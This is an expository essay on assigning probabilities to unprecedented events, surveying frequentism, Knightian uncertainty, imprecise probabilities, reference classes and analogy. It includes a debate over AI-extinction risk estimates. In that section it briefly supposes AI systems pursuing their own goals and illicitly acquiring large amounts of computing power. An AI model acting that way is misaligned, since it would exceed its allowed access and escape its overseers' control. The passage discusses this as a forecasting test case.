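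All these formulas assume that we know what happened in the past, but often we have only reports. Palonen (2016), in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, considers a case in which many witnesses report an ordinary event and one reports something unprecedented. Palonen assumes that witnesses make mistakes at some unknown rate below 20%. As the ordinary reports accumulate, the probability that the strange report is true approaches one half rather than zero, because a long run of matching reports shows both that the strange event is rare and that witnesses rarely make mistakes. The result depends on the assumption that a witness is equally likely to be wrong about an ordinary event and a strange one. That seems doubtful, since people seldom have a reason to make up an ordinary event.

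### Outcomes that nobody has listed

The methods described so far require a list of possible outcomes, but the most surprising events are often missing from anyone's list. Zabell (1991), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, gives the example of a traveller who records the animals in a new country, expects crows, and comes across a giant panda. The traveller had never thought of pandas, which is different from judging them impossible, so there was no prior for Bayes' rule to revise.

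One response is to estimate the chance of something new without saying what it will be. The English mathematician Alan Turing worked on this problem while breaking codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. I. J. Good, Turing's statistical assistant there, published the method in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is

number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

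If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 12 species have turned up only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 12%. This works because exactly 12 of the 100 birds belong to species that would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 99. Statisticians have used related methods to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew but never wrote down.

The estimate breaks down after a single observation. At that point, one kind has been seen once, so the estimated chance that the next observation will be new is 1/1, or 100%. The result is the same whether the country has one species of bird or a million, because it reflects only that the first bird is new to someone who has seen none.

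In 1838 the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan had proposed a different solution, which was to add a category for kinds that nobody has seen yet. With t known kinds and N observations, De Morgan gave this category a probability of 1/(N + t + 1). De Morgan did not really justify the rule, and Zabell uses later work by the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman to do so. We cannot give probabilities to kinds we have never thought of, but we can give them to patterns of repetition. "The third animal was like the first and unlike the second" is a pattern we could have described before we had heard of either animal. If we think that the order of the observations does not matter, and adopt a particular prior about how common the commonest kind is, the next commonest, and so on, we get a rule much like De Morgan's. When we know no kinds beforehand, the probability that the next observation will be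 new is

θ/(N + θ)

Here θ (theta) is a number we choose, and we choose a larger value if we expect more variety. De Morgan's rule is the case θ = 1.

Before any observations, this rule gives a probability of 1 that the next thing will be of a new kind, since the first thing we see has to be new. After one observation, the probability depends only on θ. It is 1/2 if θ is 1, about 91% if θ is 10, and about 9% if θ is 0.1. The observation doesn't help us choose θ, because seeing a new kind was certain for every value, which makes the likelihood ratio between any two values 1. Price had reached the same conclusion about the first throw of the die.

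A longer record helps distinguish between values of θ. After 1,000 observations, we would expect to see about 47 kinds if θ = 10, but only about two if θ = 0.1. This is useful only when we can keep sampling from one stable source, as birdwatchers can, and nobody can do that with the origin of the universe.

Zabell's method also gives no probability to any particular thing that nobody has thought of. The same problem arises when scientists compare explanations for a single event. In 1859 a careful astronomer might have assigned a 10% probability to Mercury's orbit having a cause nobody had imagined. But to update that figure with Bayes' rule, the astronomer would have needed to know how probable Mercury's path was under the unimagined explanation, and Einstein did not supply that explanation until 1915.

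## The case for giving no probability at all

Some mathematicians, economists and computer scientists think people should not give a probability at all when nobody has the means to revise it. They accept that probabilities work for dice and insurance, but deny that anyone can have a sound probability for an event with no similar events before it.

### Von Mises and the long series

The Austrian mathematician Richard von Mises took the strictest position. In 1919 he made probability a property of what he called a collective, a practically unlimited series of uniform events, such as throws of one die. The probability of a six is the limit that the proportion of sixes approaches as the throws continue. He also required the series to be random. This means that the limit stays the same if throws are selected by a rule fixed in advance, such as every third throw, so no betting system can improve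 a gambler's chances.

In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, von Mises wrote that the only aim of a theory of probability is to describe "mass phenomena and repetitive events". He held that the theory had no place for the chance of winning a battle, which happens once under conditions that never recur, or for one person's chance of dying. Yap, in *Why Read “Probability, Statistics and Truth” by Richard von Mises Now*, recounts von Mises's example of Mr X, a forty-year-old with life insurance. Of all the men insured on the same terms, a fraction of 0.011 died in their forty-first year. Von Mises called it "utter nonsense" to say that Mr X therefore had a probability of 0.011 of dying. The reference class problem also applies, since Mr X belongs to other groups with other death rates.

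Von Mises also denied that ignorance could produce a probability. Most people will say that the centre of gravity of an unknown cube is probably in the middle. He thought they say this because they have come across many other cubes, nearly all of them evenly balanced. This is a good objection to Laplace's habit of treating every possible chance as equally probable when we know nothing.

But the rule about collectives applies to all single events, not just unprecedented ones. Under it, neither Mr X's death next year nor the origin of life has a probability. Yap accepts this and advises teachers to explain that "a 60% probability of developing diabetes in 5 years" describes a group of people, not the patient who hears it.

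The patient, Mr X, still has to decide what to do. Suppose an insurer offers him a year's cover of £100,000 for £1,000. The death rate in his group makes the cover worth about £1,100 on average. But he will live through that year only once, so the average matters to him only if he treats the group's rate as his own chance. A follower of von Mises can tell him to act as if his probability of dying were 0.011, but then the two sides disagree about little more than whether to call that number a probability.

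In *Probabilities Are Single-Case, or Nothing*, Appleby argues that von Mises needed single-case probabilities himself. Since nobody can toss a coin forever, von Mises had to appeal to what would happen if someone did. Appleby imagines a coin that lands heads half the time for far longer than the age of the universe, and a quarter of the time ever after. By von Mises's definition its probability of heads is a quarter, although everyone who ever used the coin would have been right to say a half. We dismiss this case because we assume that a coin's probability of heads stays constant from toss to toss, which presupposes that each toss has a probability.

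Appleby, a physicist, also denies that learning from one trial differs in principle from learning from many. Suppose Alice spins a roulette wheel once and gets 11. If the wheel could be biased in any way, she has learned almost nothing. If she knows that shops sell only fair wheels and trick wheels that always stop at 10, she has learned for certain that hers is fair. How much she can learn from one spin depends on her background knowledge, as it did for the chemists with their one sample of bismuth. When such knowledge is incomplete, Appleby thinks we must either give up or guess, though the guess can be informed.

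Crovelli (2009), in *On the Possibility of Assigning Probabilities to Singular Cases*, offers a more familiar counterexample. Bookmakers often set odds on boxers who have never fought each other, using their ages, injuries and common opponents, and the odds are good enough to keep the bookmakers in business. This is strong evidence against von Mises's rule. It is much weaker evidence that anyone can assign a probability to an event that is the first of its kind, because there have been thousands of boxing matches, and bookmakers also protect themselves by building a margin into the odds.

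Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, reports that philosophers now seem to agree that frequency theories of probability fail, though statisticians still use them. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) still defends a simpler version, without von Mises's condition on randomness. Hubert's own version starts from physics and treats a probability as the long-run frequency that almost all starting conditions of a system would produce. He accepts that this leaves out some of what people ordinarily mean by probability, and suggests using another interpretation for the rest. If a frequency theory is limited in this way, people can still give a unique event a probability, but the number means something different from the probability of rolling a six.

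### Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight gave a more practical reason for keeping numbers out of some decisions. He sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them. We can calculate the chance of each face of a perfect die without throwing it. We can't calculate the chance that a building will burn down, but insurers can work it out from how many similar buildings have burned. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither and can only make an estimate. The situation is "so entirely unique" that there are too few others like it to show how often such estimates go wrong.

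Knight used "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot, and economists still speak of Knightian uncertainty. He thought the difference explained why businesses make profits. Some champagne bottles burst in the cellar, but the proportion hardly varies, so the maker treats the loss as a cost and passes it on to customers. If every business hazard were this predictable, competition would turn them all into costs. Profit goes to people whose judgment turns out well on hazards that nobody could measure.

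Knight, whom people often cite to justify refusing to give probabilities, conceded much to the other side. He insisted that business people do judge probabilities in unique situations, and that they also judge how far to trust those judgments. He wrote that nothing we experience is absolutely unique, so we can always find a class of similar cases if we are loose enough about similarity. He described checking a person's estimates of unique events by looking at how well that person has judged other situations. He also admitted that someone who has to bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn, knowing only that the urn holds red and black balls, must act as if the chances were equal.

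Knight himself said that his distinction between risk and uncertainty is one of degree, with well-recorded fire losses near one end and a wholly novel decision near the other. He did not dispute that people need estimates at the novel end, but he denied that those estimates measure anything outside the mind of the person making them.

### Extinction caused by AI

The most discussed recent version of the argument concerns public policy. Some AI researchers and forecasters have published estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and politicians have quoted them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can justify these figures to a sceptic.

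Narayanan and Kapoor think there are only three ways to justify a probability. The first is induction from a reference class, as in car insurance. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are our main uncertainties.

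We can also deduce a probability from a theory. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect on a particular night at exactly two thirds. He can be that precise because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Physics lets us calculate the chance of an asteroid impact in a similar way, but no tested theory describes how AI will develop or how governments will respond to it. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption weak, and it doesn't help us predict whether people would keep control.

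That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which opponents of giving a probability call a guess. These guesses vary widely, and even among the AI experts in one large forecasting tournament in 2022, the middle half of estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. A careful forecaster should also allow for the chance that every available model is wrong, and no model can provide that probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to such forecasts as a basis for government restrictions, but not in private or academic use. They argue that governments in a liberal democracy owe people an explanation before restricting what they may do, and that an unexplained number is not one. This is a stronger position than a general ban on probabilities for unique events, because it does not depend on any theory of what probability is. But they also say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk.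 That is another judgment about an event with no reference class and no tested theory, so their argument, if sound, counts against it too. They reply in advance that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a political view, and people who think the burden falls on those who impose a danger on others will not share it.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

A forecaster who cannot explain an estimate might still earn trust through a good record, as Knight suggested. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works for rare events, because someone who forecasts elections well has not shown any skill at forecasting alien landings. They also argue that ordinary scoring barely penalizes a forecaster who exaggerates small risks.

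Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each forecast events whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both know every true chance. F always reports it, and so does G, except that G never goes below 1%, even for an event with a chance of one in a million. F is clearly better. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts F and G would have to make before F had a 95% chance of the better score.

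The number of forecasts needed to detect G's habit depends on the scoring rule. It is roughly a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is about a trillion with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The numbers are this large because the habit affects only one forecast in a hundred, and the penalty on each of those is tiny compared with the effect of luck on all the others.

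These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, their scores are identical wherever the true chance is above 1%, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the comparison. About 100,000 forecasts are then enough with either score. An examiner could also look only at the questions where G said 1%. There would be about 1,000 of these, and about five of the events would happen rather than the ten that G's forecasts imply.

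The fault is hard to detect in an ordinary forecasting record, but Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call it undetectable. Someone could detect it by asking forecasters a thousand questions about unlikely events and waiting for the outcomes. But extinction cannot be one of those events, and good judgment about rare floods or rare election results might not carry over to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates upwards. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, so a forecaster with only a rough idea has reason to estimate high. They concede in a note that the score rewards reporting the average of one's range. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million should therefore say about 0.5%, which is the right answer for a person undecided between the two.

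### Alexander's defence

Earlier in 2024, the American blogger Scott Alexander defended giving probabilities to one-off events in the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him on the principle.

Alexander's first argument is that numbers are clearer than words. Everyone accepts experts saying that people probably won't land on Mars before 2050, but we may also want to know how unlikely a landing is. Reaching Pluto by 2050 and reaching the Andromeda galaxy by then are both "very unlikely", but one is far less likely than the other. A space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance of a Mars landing than for a 25% chance, and the word "unlikely" covers both. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people also interpret numbers differently. Lina Khan, then the head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called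 herself optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, which bewildered experts. Even so, listeners could tell from the number that they disagreed with her, which the word "optimistic" alone would not have shown them.

He also argues that a probability need not show how much the person giving it knows. We give 50% to heads on a fair coin, and also to heads on a coin that we know is biased when we do not know which way. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind a figure can ask. This is partly right, but the amount of evidence affects how much we should change the figure when we learn more. After ten heads in a row, someone certain that the first coin is fair should still give 50% to heads on the next toss. Someone who knew nothing about the second coin's bias should, by Laplace's rule, give 92%. Knight similarly wrote that action depends as much on confidence in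 an opinion as on the opinion itself.

Alexander's best evidence comes from Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. Its members might say that an American president has a 17% chance of being impeached. Events that they put at 17% happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who relied on their figures would do better than one who made up numbers. Alexander asks what more the 17% would need to be a real probability. If critics insist on another word, he offers "shmrobability" and says we should treat it exactly like a probability.

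That answers von Mises well, but it helps less with extinction, because the evidence for trusting the 17% is a long list of other political forecasts. Alexander grants that people should hold their probabilities about AI more lightly, but he thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion. He thinks somebody who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. If this seems absurd, he says, it is because we do know things, for instance that no technology has destroyed the world so far.

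The 50% rule is a mistake. Nobody can give 50% each to AI, a plague and a nuclear war as the first thing to wipe out humanity, since the total would be 150%. The rule works for his coins only because heads and tails are interchangeable to someone who doesn't know which way the coin is biased. But his main point does not depend on the rule. No real person starts from complete ignorance, and the harder question is what we can conclude from what we know.

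### When rival accounts fit the same record

A newer objection to these numbers is consistent with Bayes' rule. A probability is called canonical if every reasonable scientific account, given the available evidence, leads to about the same figure. The chance that a known asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, because each new sighting narrows down its orbit and brings everyone's estimates closer together. The objection is that the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe with a disputed mechanism is not canonical, and that more evidence of the kind we have will not make it so.

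Suppose that on one account of AI the chance of catastrophe is 50%, and on another it is 1%. Ann gives the first account a weight of 90% and Ben gives it 10%, so Ann's overall estimate is about 45% and Ben's is about 6%. If a year passes without a catastrophe and both accounts predicted everything that happened in it equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and Ann and Ben should keep their estimates, however many such years pass.

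The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a rule for setting the starting weights, or priors. It gives higher priors to simpler hypotheses, and measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses the hypothesis. Each extra bit of length halves the prior. But the length depends on the programming language, and people who start from different basic concepts are like programmers who use different languages. A hypothesis that Ann can state in a line may take Ben a page. The disagreement is limited, because a program that translates one language into the other has a fixed length. If the programs for translating in both directions total ten bits, Ann's odds and Ben's odds can differ by a factor of at most 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, which is still enough for Ben to doubt a hypothesis that Ann finds nearly certain.

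New evidence can even make people disagree more. Suppose an AI system finds many security flaws in widely used software. Ann may take this as a sign that AI is becoming dangerous, and Ben as a sign that defenders will be able to fix the flaws before attackers exploit them.

One objection is that people can learn about an event from its mechanism without any past cases. For example, the inhabitants of an Earth-sized planet that no meteor has ever struck might see an object the size of our Moon heading straight for them. They know a great deal of physics and geology, so it would be silly of them to call their chance of survival unknowable. Defenders of the argument agree, but reply that nobody on the planet disputes how the collision would work, whereas the dispute about AI is over the mechanism itself.

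The objector can answer that there is plenty of evidence about mechanisms. People who disagree about AI argue about algorithms, economics and politics, and they check each other's models against facts in those fields. Surely, the objector says, a perfectly patient reasoner could resolve the dispute. The defenders reply that the amount of evidence doesn't matter if every piece is equally probable on both accounts.

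The defenders are right about the arithmetic, but they assume, and need to show, that the likelihood ratio is 1 or very close to it. If each of fifty independent findings is only 1.1 times as probable on one account as on the other, the combined ratio is about 117. In practice, people who expect AI systems to pursue their own goals and people who don't should make different predictions about how systems will behave in tests, long before any catastrophe.

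The defenders can always get round this by adjusting the losing account to fit the test results while keeping its prediction about catastrophe. But the same move is possible with asteroids, since a theory on which gravity will switch off next Tuesday fits every observation so far as well as Newton's does. Goodman's "grue" makes the same point. We trust the forecast of a collision because nobody gives the odd theory a serious prior, so agreement about asteroids also rests partly on shared starting beliefs. The difference is that physicists share them and people who argue about AI do not. That is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who presents a single figure for AI catastrophe as a measurement, but it does not show that the figure must stay disputed.

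The defenders themselves suggest that the two sides agree in advance on an event that would have to come before any catastrophe, and on which direction it should shift their views. For a new pandemic, the event could be sustained spread from person to person. For AI, it could be a system illicitly acquiring a hundred million dollars' worth of computing power. Both sides would then accept as evidence whether such events happen, and how often.

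They also say that some catastrophes are too poorly defined to have a probability. Some writers define an existential catastrophe as anything that permanently destroys humanity's potential, but no finite stretch of history can show that a loss is permanent, since people might recover later. Any test that sorts possible futures after a limited time will therefore misclassify some of them. This is a fair complaint about that definition, but it does not apply to a question such as whether any human beings will be alive in 2100.

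### A range in place of a number

Someone who thinks that a single number claims too much can give a range. In 1996 the Australian statistician Peter Walley proposed a rule for doing this from a record of trials. If an event has happened in k of n trials, the probability that it will happen in the next one lies between

k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s)

Here s is a number we choose, usually 1 or 2. Walley's rule adds s imaginary trials to the record, as Laplace's adds two, but it allows for the event happening in anywhere from none to all of them. With s = 2, Laplace's figure is always in the middle of the range.

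| Trials without the event | Laplace's figure | Walley's range (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| 1 | 33% | 0 to 67% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0 to 17% |
| 80 | 1.2% | 0 to 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0 to 0.2% |

Walley's range has a clear advantage over Laplace's figure when we know little. Before any trials it runs from 0 to 100%, so it does not treat ignorance as an even chance. It also does not depend on how many outcomes we list. If a strange die comes up four on its first throw, Laplace's method gives another four a probability between 2% and 67%, depending on the list, while Walley's rule gives a range of 33% to 100% for every list.

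However, a range is harder to act on. Suppose a kind of accident has not happened in 80 years and would cost £1 billion, and a precaution for the coming year would cost £10 million. The precaution pays for itself on average if the chance of the accident is above 1%. The range runs from 0 to 2.4%, so it doesn't settle whether to take the precaution. If the accident would cost only £100 million, the chance would have to be above 10%, and we can safely skip the precaution. But the bottom of the range stays at zero until the event happens, so until then the range alone can't show that a precaution is worth its cost, however terrible the event would be. Someone who wants protection against the worst case can use the top of the range instead, but before any trials the top is 100%, so they would have to treat every conceivable disaster as certain.

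The other objection is that a completely open range never narrows. Suppose we refuse to rule out any starting probability between 0 and 100% that the early Earth's air was rich in methane. Ten independent results, each three times as probable if the air was rich in methane as if it was not, multiply the odds by about 59,000. That raises a starting probability of one in a billion to only about 0.006%, and the range always includes lower starting points that end up lower still. The range therefore still covers everything from 0 to 100%, even though every probability inside it has risen.

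Walley's rule avoids this because s limits the weight of a starting opinion. With s = 2, no starting opinion counts for more than two real trials. But that limit is a judgment about the world, the kind of judgment that using a range of probabilities was supposed to let us avoid. It also helps only when there are trials to count, and there are none for the origin of the universe.

A range is more useful when background facts rule out some of the starting probabilities. Appleby describes a machine that shows a random 20-digit number at the press of a button. The maker is known to have sold a faulty batch, whose numbers always begin with ten zeros. We buy one machine, press the button once, and see ten leading zeros. This is ten billion times as probable if the machine is faulty, but we do not know what share of the machines are faulty. We can still be fairly sure that the maker has not sold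 more machines than there are people on Earth. If the batch contained at least a thousand machines, the share is at least about one in eight million, and after one press the probability that ours is faulty lies between 99.9% and 100%.

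## Choosing which past cases to compare

The buyer of the random-number machine could put limits on the share of faulty machines because those from the same maker were the obvious ones to count. With an unprecedented event, it is rarely obvious which past cases to count. As Swinburne pointed out, everything is unique under some description and shares other descriptions with countless things, so somebody has to decide which shared descriptions matter.

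### Venn's consumptive Englishman

Choosing which past cases to compare is difficult even when the prediction is about an ordinary person. The English logician John Venn imagined trying to predict whether John Smith, a man of thirty who lives in India and has cancer, would live another year. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men of thirty live another year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer.

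Venn thought choosing a class was manageable when one class lies inside another. If Smith is thirty and has cancer, figures for men of thirty with cancer suit him better than figures for all men of thirty. In his view, we should keep narrowing the class as long as it has enough cases to give a steady rate.

It is harder to choose between classes that merely overlap. Suppose nine out of ten English people who move to Madeira are worse off for it, while nine out of ten people with tuberculosis who move there are better off. Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, wants to know whether to go. Both figures can be true whatever happens to people like him. Suppose 1,000 English people and 1,000 people with tuberculosis have gone to Madeira, and 50 people belong to both groups. All 50 could be among the 100 English people who benefited, or all 50 could be among the 100 people with tuberculosis who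 got worse.

Most of us, like Venn, would classify Smith by his lungs, because the state of a man's lungs probably affects his health more than his birthplace does. That is a warranting fact, like the chemists' knowledge that samples of an element are alike, and neither table contains it. An insurer could do without it for a while by pricing Smith from either table and breaking even over all the customers in that table, until customers noticed which description of themselves got them a lower price. But when an event happens only once, there are no other cases over which errors could average out.

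### The narrowest class with a record

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach turned Venn's advice into a rule. In *Probability and Induction*, a chapter of a 1938 book, he considers a man of forty with tuberculosis and recommends "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics", in this case tubercular men of forty. A careful doctor will use an X-ray to narrow the class further. The doctor need not narrow it to patients whose names begin with the same letter, because that doesn't change the death rate.

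Reichenbach justified the rule by arguing that it produces more correct predictions. Suppose half of a group of patients die. A doctor who predicts death for all of them will be right half the time. If an X-ray splits the group into two equal parts, with death rates of 25% and 75%, the doctor can predict survival in the first and death in the second, and will be right 75% of the time.

The rule depends on having a record for the narrow class. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, point out that the class of people identical to a given person in every way is empty. An insurer can widen the class a little and find thousands of similar people. For an unprecedented event, any class limited to events of that kind is also empty, and we could widen it in several directions.

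Roth and Tolbert illustrate the trouble with a puzzle about a rodeo. A thousand people attend and only ten pay. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether we class him with the crowd, the Scouts or the Canadians, and neither of the two smaller groups contains the other. (As it happens, these numbers clear him. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them was both. If twenty people had paid, the counts would not settle it.)

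When reference classes conflict like this, Reichenbach advised withholding judgment until we have statistics on cases that belong to both. That works for the Madeira example, where such statistics could be collected, but not for an event that has never happened.

He did have an answer for events that never recur. Our decision about each one belongs to the long series of all our decisions, including everyday ones like ringing doorbells and posting letters, and a person who always bets on the more probable outcome will be right most often over the whole series. This is a good reason to act on a probability once we have one, but it is not a way to find that probability.

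The American philosopher Henry Kyburg (2013) offers a repair in *Objective Probability*, where he denies that events divide into unique and repeatable ones. Nobody can repeat a particular toss of a coin, yet it belongs to a kind that we know a lot about. Similarly, we can estimate how likely a friend called Sam is to be at home this evening, because we know roughly how often he goes to the cinema. Kyburg therefore allows statistics to be approximate. If we know nothing about a class, we can say only that the frequency lies between 0 and 100%.

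In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, Thorn explains how this changes the choice of class. Suppose that 25% of Californians have a degree, and that we know only that the figure for southern Californians lies between 10% and 40%. That range doesn't conflict with the precise figure, so we can use 25% for a southern Californian. An empty class, or a class with one member, has a range of 0 to 100%, which never conflicts with another figure, so we can set that class aside.

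Kyburg's repair lets us use a broader class when the narrow one is empty, but the broader class may be a poor guide. A rocket plane of a new design is a flying machine, and we know the crash rate of flying machines very precisely because nearly all are airliners. The precision of that rate is no reason to trust it for the rocket plane.

### What the record cannot choose

Thorn also describes classes that nobody would use but that are hard to exclude. Suppose we want to know whether Flint, the neighbour's dachshund, will live to twelve. One such class contains Flint and all the dachshunds that died before twelve. It is narrower than the class of dachshunds, and we know that almost none of its members reach twelve, so under Reichenbach's rule we should expect Flint to die before twelve.

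Philosophers usually compare this trick to Goodman's grue puzzle, in which the same observations of emeralds support predicting both that later ones will be green and that they will be blue.

The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but that does not show that the word is more artificial than "green". Goodman made this point in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with a companion word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before the date if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", so for that person "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date.

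Goodman's solution was to look at how people have used the words. We have made many successful predictions with "green" and none with "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. This is sensible for emeralds but offers little help with unprecedented events. People often have to invent classes for such events, such as "technologies that could end civilisation", and a new class has no history of successful predictions.

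### A problem for every theory of probability

It is tempting to blame all this on theories that define probability as a frequency, as von Mises did. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every other theory that gives real guidance has the same problem in some form:

- Laplace's approach divides the possibilities into equally probable cases, and the answer depends on how we divide them, as it did with the strange die.
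- Logical theories measure how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, so the answer depends on which evidence we put in and which language we state it in.
- Propensity theories treat probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and someone has to say which features define the set-up.

Some theories of probability avoid the choice of a comparison group, including the Bayesian view if it requires only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with one another. But on this view, we can't criticize either someone who gives John Smith a 3% chance of surviving the year or someone who gives him 97%. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories, because they leave it unclear why anyone should be guided by the numbers. If we add a rule that beliefs should match known frequencies, we again have to choose which group's frequency to use.

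Devanesan (2023) makes a similar point about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. Another philosopher, Jonathan Fuller, had proposed that doctors treat a patient's probability as a degree of belief. Devanesan replies that the real difficulty is still to decide what objective considerations the belief should rest on.

Hájek divides the problem in two and thinks one part, the metaphysical problem, can be dissolved. This is the question of what John Smith's probability of dying really is when the classes he belongs to give different probabilities. Hájek answers that Smith has no probability of dying until we specify a class, just as there is no distance to Paris until we say from where. Mathematicians usually start with unconditional probabilities and use them to define conditional ones, such as the probability of death given cancer. Hájek would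 start with the conditional ones. Smith then has one probability of dying given his age and another given his illness, and the two are as compatible as the distances to Paris from London and from Rome.

Hájek concedes that an epistemological problem remains, which is to decide which of these conditional probabilities Smith should act on. The natural answer is the probability given everything Smith knows. This is the right aim for a novel event, but no record contains that probability, so someone has to judge it from classes of past cases that fit the event less well.

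### Many predictions at once

Roth and Tolbert found that the problem shrinks when someone has to make thousands of predictions. Two computer models that predict which patients will return to a hospital within twelve weeks could match every statistic anyone has checked and still disagree about many patients.

In that case, the patients the models disagree about form a new class to check. Suppose one model gives 1,000 patients an average 30% chance of coming back and the other gives them 10%. If 280 of them come back, the second model is badly wrong about this group, and if 200 come back, both are. Since no count can fit both models, the hospital can always correct at least one of them, which lowers that model's average Brier score. The score cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop, and by then the models agree about nearly everyone.

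Roth and Tolbert work out how much data this takes. Ignoring constant factors, the hospital needs roughly 800 rounds of correction and 34,000 records for two fairly accurate models to agree to within five percentage points on 95% of patients. These numbers don't depend on how much the hospital records about each patient or how complicated the models are.

None of this helps with a single event, because the group that two people disagree about then has only one member. If one of them estimates 30%, the other estimates 10%, and the event happens, the likelihood ratio is only three to one, so anyone who strongly preferred the 10% estimate could reasonably keep most of that preference. Roth and Tolbert accept that data cannot resolve the problem for one individual.

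### What makes an analogy good

If no class of past events fits, we can still compare the new event with one or two old ones and judge how good the comparison is. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled laboratory electricity. For example, both gave light, moved in crooked lines, travelled through metals and killed animals. Pointed metal rods attracted electricity in his experiments, and Franklin guessed that they would attract lightning too. French experimenters confirmed this in 1752, when they drew sparks from a tall iron rod during a thunderstorm.

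In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes recommends weighing the known likenesses between cases, which he calls the positive analogy, against the known differences, the negative analogy. His most useful idea is that the past cases should also differ from one another. Hume had remarked that eggs look alike but do not all taste alike, and Keynes replied that Hume should have tried eggs from town and country, in January and in June. If twelve eggs come from one farm in one week, the farm, the week or the egg itself could account for the taste, but twelve eggs with little else in common rule out most of the alternatives. Franklin's prediction about lightning would have been safer if points had attracted electricity from sparks of many sizes. Lightning was far larger than any spark he had made, so he had little evidence about whether size mattered.

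The British philosopher Mary Hesse thought that a likeness between two cases supports an inference only if it is causally connected to the feature being inferred. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), she distinguished the resemblances between two cases from the causal relations within each. Franklin's list supports his inference because one thing, electricity, apparently produced both the items on the list and the attraction to points. Reid's comparison of the planets provides no support for life on other planets, since no known causal relation connects the Earth's having a moon with its having inhabitants. Hesse also required that the new case not be known to lack anything essential to the causal relation.

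In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), the philosopher Paul Bartha made this into a procedure. We first state, as explicitly as possible, how the known features in the old case are linked to the one we want to predict. Then we check whether we have reason to think that anything the link depends on fails in the new case. If we have no such reason, the prediction is plausible enough to take seriously. Franklin's prediction passes, because nobody had a reason to think that points work only on small sparks.

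Bartha's test suits unprecedented events better than counting similarities does, because it shows what we would have to find out. A prediction that passes is worth investigating, but the test doesn't give it a probability. The test also works poorly when nobody can say what the link depends on, as when the mechanism is disputed.

### Black holes in the laboratory

Physicists have an analogy that tests these ideas. In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off a faint thermal glow. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would have a temperature of about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero. The cosmic microwave background is more than 40 million times hotter and would hide the glow, so nobody has seen it.

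In 1981 the Canadian physicist William Unruh noticed that a moving fluid could behave like a black hole. If a fluid speeds up until it flows faster than sound, sound waves beyond that point cannot travel back upstream, just as light cannot escape from a black hole. The same equation describes both, so the fluid should give off a faint sound that matches the glow Hawking predicted for black holes. Jeff Steinhauer and colleagues at the Technion in Israel built such a flow in a cloud of ultracold rubidium atoms. In 2019 they reported sound with a thermal spectrum at the temperature the theory predicted.

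Under Keynes's method, this analogy is weak, since a cloud of atoms a fraction of a millimetre long and a collapsed star differ in nearly everything. Hesse thought that a shared mathematical form was not enough unless the things themselves were also alike. Bartha's method raises a more specific worry. Hawking's calculation traces the black hole's glow back to waves so short that no known theory covers them. The equation for the fluid also fails for very short waves, because a fluid consists of atoms. The experiment suggests that this failure doesn't matter in a fluid, but it is still unknown whether it matters in a black hole.

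The philosophers Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued in 2017 that the experiment can be evidence about black holes. They relied on the shared equation and on a 2005 result by Unruh and Ralf Schützhold, which showed that the effect survives under a wide range of assumptions about what happens at very short distances. If that is why the fluid emits sound, and black holes fall within the same range, then the sound is evidence that black holes emit radiation.

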